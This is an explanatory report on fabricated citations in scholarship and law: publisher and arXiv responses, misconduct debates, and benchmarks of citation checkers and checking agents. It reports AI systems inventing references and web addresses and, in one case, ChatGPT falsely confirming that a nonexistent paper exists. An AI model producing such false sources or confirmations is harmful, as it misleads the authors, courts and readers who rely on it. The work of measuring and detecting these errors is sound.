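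The two editors of an education journal and their deputy wrote an editorial on attacks on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references were fabricated or misattributed, according to The EDU Ledger's *Journal Editors Use Fake Citations In Their Own Op-Ed* (2026). Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three to verify the references and retracted the editorial when their answers did not address the concerns.

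The *DARU* article criticised PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, as vulnerable to misuse. Commenters there soon found five references in its reference list that don't appear to exist and three with wrong DOIs or links. One nonexistent article, supposedly in *Nature*, is credited to a co-founder of Retraction Watch, so that site has an interest in the case. The *DARU* article was still unchanged on November 4, 2026, when Retraction Watch published "A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference".

 

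Some publishers decline to act. Vainker (2026), in *The Committee on Publication Ethics*, describes two education articles that together contain eight fake references. Google Scholar lists one of these references, a meta-analysis, as cited 449 times. Vainker reported both articles to the publisher, Wiley, which told him in April 2026 that it would take no action. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, replied that the matter fell within "the scope of editorial decision making". Vainker is the complainant and gives only his side. His inference that the articles were "clearly generated by AI" also goes too far, since a model may have supplied only a few references.

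The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article and then wrote to the six scholars it had falsely cited. One of them, Sarah Richardson of Harvard, suspects that most such citations are never discovered, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

### Two reports for governments

In May 2025 a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of its more than 500 citations were to studies that did not exist. The report credited one to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written it. The *Washington Post* found links containing "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT can leave in copied text. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the file the same day.

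Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report reviewing the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent academic works. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o, and it repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a foundation.

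### arXiv's one-year ban

On May 14, 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output, such as hallucinated references or a leftover model-written note to fill in real numbers. They are banned for one year, after which a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" must accept each paper before they can post it on arXiv (Dietterich, 2026). Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that the announcement was a thread on X, not a formal page on arXiv's site.

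arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder second stage. He told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Only "in a number of cases" will they have to submit peer-reviewed work first, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers.

arXiv uses a program to detect suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers already online. Moderators then verify the evidence, according to TechSpot, and a section chair must confirm any ban, according to The Next Web. Authors can appeal. When a critic predicted that arXiv would punish unknown researchers and spare famous ones, Dietterich agreed that both the program and the moderators could be biased and invited researchers to study them.

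All co-authors who agreed to be listed are normally responsible for the whole paper. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the group to find and punish whoever posted the paper, though it might also suspend that person.

The number of people arXiv has banned is unclear. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in *Nature*, mentions a group of authors banned in May over hallucinated references but doesn't say how many. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the rule widely. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he says that thousands of arXiv manuscripts a year probably contain such references, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv pursues only a few, he says, authors have little reason to change.

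The psychologist Brian Nosek told Nature he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. If he is right, banning them would save moderators a lot of work. But Zhao and colleagues found fabricated references spread thinly across many otherwise normal papers, so most fabricated references would remain after such bans.

In October 2026 arXiv also limited each author to two submissions a month. It had received 40,363 papers in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier (Gault, 2026). That is about 135 papers for each of its nearly 300 volunteer moderators. Submissions still rose to 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One physicist pointed out that co-authors can get around the cap by taking turns to submit. The cap may give moderators more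 time per paper, but it doesn't directly address fabricated references.

### Conferences and publishers

The main machine-learning conferences allow authors to use language models and hold authors responsible for the result, but they differ on disclosure and penalties. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a model in their papers. In November 2025 its organisers said that hallucinated references broke its code of ethics and that they would reject papers containing them without review. In 2025 NeurIPS required disclosure only when a model was an important part of the research method, not when it was used for editing. ICML banned model-written text in 2023, except as experimental material, and later dropped the ban.

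After GPTZero reported fabricated citations in accepted NeurIPS papers, the organisers told *Fortune* that incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. The *PNAS* paper described something very similar.

Bienz and colleagues want conferences to reject without review any paper that has nonexistent references, and to ask authors for a DOI or a copy of any source that is hard to find. The second proposal would put the work on the author, who supposedly has the source and, if honest, could usually comply in minutes.

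Several journals already use automated tools to check references. The publisher of *Science* told the news site STAT in May 2026 that it used such tools and had found no fabricated references in its published papers. 李 and 梅 report that the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they had tools to verify citations, and that PLOS was still exploring its options. It is unclear from these statements how many false references the tools miss.

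Topaz and colleagues propose that every publisher run such checks before peer review and that papers carry a mark showing their references have been verified. They also want retraction databases to record fabricated references as a separate category, so that people can count how often publishers act. For papers already published, they ask for a prompt correction or retraction when the false references affect the conclusions.

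### Misconduct or error

Howard Bauchner, a former editor of *JAMA*, called for a stricter response in a comment published with the audit. He argued that fabricating references is misconduct and that any paper containing a fabricated reference should be retracted, whatever its conclusions.

US federal rules don't make clear whether citing a nonexistent source is research misconduct. They limit misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and exclude honest error. Fabrication means making up data or results, and a reference is not obviously either. Bienz and colleagues argue that citations are part of the evidence for a claim, so inserting references to works that don't exist is indistinguishable from falsification. Even on that view, a finding of misconduct requires showing that the author was at least reckless. That is easier to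 show for an author who asks a chatbot for ten supporting papers and pastes them in unread than for one who asks it to format ten papers they have read.

Dietterich questions whether the rest of a paper can be trusted if its authors didn't check something as simple as a reference. That is a fair reason to examine a paper more closely, but nobody seems to have measured whether papers with fabricated references contain more errors in their data or analysis than similar papers without them. Without that evidence, one false reference is a weak basis for discarding an experiment.

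The role of the reference matters more than the definition. An invented paper cited in the background paragraph of a laboratory study can be removed without changing the result. A meta-analysis combines the results of earlier studies, so if one of those studies were invented, some of the data would be too. In the *Lancet* audit, review articles, which depend on their sources in a similar way, had a higher rate of fabricated references than research papers.

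Accusing someone of misconduct also requires more certainty than correcting a reference. Times Higher Education's *Broken citation or academic misconduct?* (2026) warns that people, tools and publishing platforms can introduce errors. Most of the suspicious-looking references in Denny and colleagues' audit were not fabricated. In September 2026 Sweden's national misconduct committee dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI whose book allegedly contained hallucinated references. She denied the allegation and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

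A reference that doesn't exist shows that the author never opened the source, but not that they used a language model. They may have copied the invented title from Google Scholar in good faith, as Bienz and colleagues point out. Such a reference is therefore not the "incontrovertible evidence" of language model use that arXiv's rule requires.

If the link that Zhao and colleagues found between fabricated references and short publication records holds generally, the harshest penalties would often fall on the people with the least experience. A one-year ban from arXiv covers a large part of a doctorate, and a newcomer may find it harder than a professor to regain access by getting papers into peer-reviewed venues. Retractions can also have lasting effects. India's main research funder will soon require applicants to declare any retractions, according to Times Higher Education's *Do we need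 harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*.

Joint responsibility also puts people who write many papers at greater risk. If 1% of papers contain a fabricated reference and the papers are independent, a student who signs one paper in a year has a 1% chance of signing one with a fabricated reference, while a professor who signs ten has a chance of almost 10%. Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor of education, argues in ScienceAlert that banning dozens of authors for one person's false reference is too harsh when authors face no ban for poor evidence or illogical arguments. He would have software check the references and a person review whatever it flags. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud in Berlin, supports the ban because she thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills, companies that sell authorship of papers.

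A journal could avoid much of this dispute by first asking the author for the real source. If the author can produce it and the findings stand, a public correction is enough. Otherwise, retraction is reasonable even if no one can prove misconduct. Taylor & Francis handled the editorial in roughly this way. Journals could then reserve bans for people who repeatedly cite fabricated sources or lie about having done so, much as judges have punished concealment more heavily than the original mistake.

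### Why courts act faster

In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers questioned the invented cases two weeks after the filing, and the judge imposed a penalty within four months. The lawyers were paid to defeat the argument those cases supported, whereas a scientific paper has no opposing side. Volunteers found the errors in the *DARU* article, and Vainker received only two refusals in response to his complaint.

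A judge has no stake in how a false citation got into a brief and usually gives public reasons for a penalty. But a publisher that retracts a paper admits that its own editors and reviewers missed the problem, and COPE would not overrule Wiley's decision to do nothing. Delay also does more harm in science, because other researchers can cite a paper as soon as it appears, whereas a judge can deal with a false citation before ruling on the argument.

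Courts can also hold a named person responsible, usually the lawyer who signed the filing. Journals could do the same by having one author certify that they have opened every cited source. That would spare co-authors who had no part in the references, and it would make recklessness easier to prove. Certification might not prevent many errors, since LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata* without reading any of the cases it cited.

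## Checking citations by machine

Software can do some of the checking that lawyers, authors and reviewers skip. How much it can do depends on whether it can read the sources or only search an index.

### Looking up a case

Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* explains how CourtListener's lookup service works. A program called Eyecite scans up to about 50 pages of text for case citations and corrects non-standard abbreviations, so "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". The service then searches about 18.1 million stored citations for each one's volume, reporter and page. It returns the matching case, or more than one for a few citations. Otherwise, it reports that it found no match or that the reporter doesn't exist, as with "33 Umbrella 422". The service doesn't look up statutes or law journals.

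A match shows that a case exists at that location, but the software still has to compare the names. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI extracts citations with an OpenAI model, looks them up on CourtListener and rejects names that are less than 80% similar. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi tested it on the filing from *Mata* for LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025). It flagged all the invented cases in about 50 seconds, and it also caught the fake citations he had planted in one of his own old briefs.

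The checker also rejected some of Ambrogi's real citations. Several had only a Westlaw number, which CourtListener couldn't match. Another failed because he had written "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice", which made the names only 71.7% similar. He didn't mind, since he would rather check a few good citations than miss a bad one.

A licence to commercial databases can reduce these false alarms. Clearbrief says in LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) that it matches Westlaw numbers to cases in LexisNexis, Fastcase and vLex, and that users can upload any case it can't display. People who can't pay for such a product still get the false alarms.

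### Looking up a paper

Checkers for scientific references compare more fields, usually the title, authors, year, journal and DOI. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, ranging from works nobody could find to wrong DOIs.

| Program | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
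|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but more than half of its warnings were wrong. The programs often split references incorrectly when reading a PDF, and their databases lack many real works. HalRef is designed for the page layout of one family of computing conferences, which may explain its poor result. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document, so the ranking could easily change.

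Searching the web for a missing work can wrongly confirm that it exists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay describes asking the free version of ChatGPT about a nonexistent paper that Google Scholar listed with 43 citations. ChatGPT replied that the paper existed and gave as evidence a page from another journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question.

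### Letting code write the reference

Academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit can avoid most invented references by never asking the model to write one. Tay describes a typical design:

1. The software searches an index of papers and labels each result, for example R1 or R2.
2. The model writes its answer from those results and cites only the labels.
3. Ordinary code checks that every label belongs to a retrieved paper. If one doesn't, the model has to try again.
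4. Code replaces each label with the stored title, authors and link.

A model could still produce a false label, but the code would reject it. Some of the companies don't publish their designs, so their products may differ in the details.

Tay tested a citation-checking service on 50 references from Consensus and 50 from Undermind. It matched 93, of which 14 had small errors, mostly in the year or the journal. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay checked them by hand and found that all seven were real. Some had no DOI, and one paper called "Cite Unseen" was listed as "Unseen".

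Finding no fabrications among 100 references is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Older studies that Tay cites also found essentially no invented references in tools of this kind.

If the index contains a wrong year or a fake paper, the code will still copy it. The model can also attach R1 to a claim that came from R2, or misread R1, and the label check will catch neither mistake.

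### Checking web addresses

General-purpose chatbots can't easily use this design because they search the open web rather than a fixed collection. Many companies also offer *deep-research agents*, which search over many steps and write a long report with links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions.

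Researchers requested each web address the systems gave. If an address failed, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, where a copy would show that the page had once existed. They counted dead addresses with no archived copy as hallucinated. By that measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses were hallucinated, depending on the system.

Only two of the ten models were deep-research agents. Google's, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate at 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. Together, the agents had a rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, so the comparison reflects that product more than deep research in general.

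Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. That is doubtful, because a real page that vanished before anyone archived it would count as hallucinated.

They then gave three models a tool that runs the same test, so each could replace bad addresses before finishing its answer. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final figures may be slightly too low, because a separate breakdown of the final answers lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as hallucinated, which doesn't fit a total of 0.6%. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked it, though most of those pages were live or behind a barrier.

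The models may have improved partly by citing less. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question in an earlier experiment and 11 when it had the tool. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed, so 7.5% of its final links were still bad.

### Agents that check legal citations

A checking agent is a language model that can run several searches, choosing each one based on what the last one found. To test such agents, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short legal texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT was released, and the researchers planted errors of the five types described earlier in half of them. The other 300 are statements of holdings that language models wrote for Dahl and colleagues' test. Models had to find the errors in 390 of the texts.

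The agent first lists every citation, quotation and holding in the text. It then takes up to 30 steps, such as looking up a case on CourtListener, searching inside an opinion or searching the web. After each step it updates the list, marking every item as correct, hallucinated or pending.

The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of warnings that are right, with recall $R$, the share of errors found:

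$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. Solving for precision gives

$$P = \frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1} = \frac{0.550 \times 0.844}{2 \times 0.844 - 0.550} \approx 40.8\%$$

which is also the precision that Liu and colleagues report. The match indicates that they calculated F1 from totals for the whole test and didn't average the scores of individual texts. About six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were false alarms. Without tools, its recall was only 58.2%.

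The newest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. Its precision was much better, at 76.1%, but its recall was 62.8%, for an F1 score of 68.8%. The table shows the share of each type of error that the two agents found.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
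| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

A lawyer checking a draft might prefer GPT-5, since a false alarm only leads to an extra lookup. A judge deciding whether to question a lawyer about a brief has more reason to prefer Opus. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better.

Missing data caused many of the false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Opus 11%. When GPT-5 couldn't find a case known only as 2006 WL 644442, it searched the web, found another court document that cited the case, and correctly accepted it. Opus often searched for the opinion itself, which can confirm that a case exists but not that its Westlaw number is right.

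GPT-5 also looked up the same citation more than once in 40% of the texts and ran out of steps in 30%, even though half of the texts contained no more than two citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. Still, the agent found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made without AI, such as writing 587 U.S. 460 instead of 567 U.S. 460.

People can now try something similar without building an agent. Claude has been able to search CourtListener directly since May 2026 (O'Diah, 2026, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*).

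### False alarms when errors are rare

Tests of citation checkers usually contain a much higher proportion of errors than real documents do. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested scientific checkers on 2,889 sound references and 467 faulty ones from real papers, so about 14% were faulty.

Their own system reads the references from a PDF and compares each with a store of references it has already verified. If it finds no match, it searches the web, then scholarly sources such as Google Scholar if that also fails. A language model then decides whether the title, authors and other details match. The system caught 444 of the 467 faulty references and wrongly flagged 149 sound ones, so 75% of its warnings were right. GPT-5.2 caught 366 but wrongly flagged 1,379. On the group's artificial test set, GPT-5.2 had flagged none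 of the 3,586 sound references, so good results on artificial tests may not hold for real papers.

The share of warnings that are right depends on how common errors are. If a share $\pi$ of references are faulty, and a checker catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, its precision is

$$P = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The *CiteAudit* system flags 95.1% of fabricated references ($r$) and 5.2% of sound ones ($f$). At the 1.91% fabrication rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for SSRN, only 26% of its warnings would be correct. At their 0.27% rate for PubMed Central, about 5% would be. The percentage falls, even with $r$ and $f$ unchanged, because the system would check many more sound references for each fabricated one.

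Those percentages are somewhat too pessimistic, because the system also flags citations that get a real paper's details wrong, and these errors are more common than fabrications and worth correcting. Even so, a paper with 40 sound references would receive about two false warnings. An author could deal with those in a few minutes, but a publisher that automatically rejected any paper with a warning would turn away most honest authors.

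*Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested its checker on 100 references that were all known to be fabricated, and acknowledges that a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. A test like this can't show how often a checker flags real references by mistake. The checker's results also varied from run to run, because it uses a language model to extract the references.

### Reading the source

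To find unsupported citations, a program has to read the source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court, along with one claim at a time. The models had to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the decision. The test, called PARCEL, has 3,396 claims.

Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 97% correct, and five other models scored 90% or more. Contradictions were easier to detect than missing support. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't address. Llama 3.3 accepted almost half of the unaddressed claims. The hardest claims to reject were those that mentioned a relevant precedent the decision never cites.

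These scores are much higher than those on LePhantomCite, probably in part because the models didn't have to find the opinion. If so, free access to court opinions could improve citation checking as much as better models would.

The test has some weaknesses. A language model, apparently Gemini 3 Flash itself, wrote the claims, which may have helped that model's score. Some of the labels are also debatable. One claim describes an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". Demir and Canbaz say the decision doesn't support this claim because it gives only the section number of the offence, but many lawyers would disagree.

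There were 290 claims that at least three of the seven models got wrong, but only eight that all seven got wrong. Checking a claim with several models, and reading the source when they disagree, should therefore catch many of the errors that a single model misses.

### Getting a model to decline

Another approach is to detect uncertainty and stop the answer before it reaches the user. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, does this by asking a model the same question several times. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and calculates

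$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If ten answers all mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. If they split eight to two, it is 0.5, and if all ten differ, it is 2.3. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. The method misses errors that the model repeats consistently, and it needs several answers to every question.

More recent *decision models* return a probability for each of a fixed set of options, including "none of these", instead of writing text. Demir tested four of them on the missing holdings described earlier. Jev, the most cautious, picked a wrong holding in 30% of cases, against 38% for the best ordinary model. However, it also chose "none of these" for 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding, while no ordinary model did so for more than 8%.

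Combining the two kinds of model worked better. By itself, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a wrong holding for 18.4% of questions, counting both those with a correct option and those without. Demir then accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong holdings fell to 9.4%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed (78.5% to 78.0%). The combination cost about 1% more and took more human time, because unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7% of questions.

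Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If it is $k$ times as bad, the second model pays off when

$$k > \frac{12.7-3.0}{18.4-9.4} \approx 1.1$$

A wrong citation in a court filing is surely more than 1.1 times as bad as an extra lookup. But almost one answer in ten would still be wrong, so a lawyer would have to read the cases even when both models agreed.

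### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have a far stronger safeguard in proof assistants such as Lean. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and results it has already checked. It rejects a line containing $a-b$ if only $b-a$ follows. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on how confident the surrounding prose sounds.

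On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. About 45% came with code for checking the proofs, according to the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean catches in fully formal proofs.

People still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the paper's description of it. Lean also doesn't check the rest of the paper, so a manuscript with a correct proof could still contain a citation that credits an earlier result to an article that doesn't exist.

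Law has no equivalent because its arguments rarely follow from fixed premises. A program can count the 60 days allowed for an appeal against a federal agency, but someone has to decide whether the opponent is one. A computer could not have worked out from a set of rules how many asbestos claims were too many for the joint trial in *Malcolm*. Lawyers can also disagree about what a case decided, and a higher court can overrule the decision.

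In most empirical science, the premises are observations. Software can check that a paper's averages follow from its data, or rerun the whole analysis, but it can't confirm from the data file that the patients existed, that the researchers measured them properly, or that the same treatment would help anyone else.
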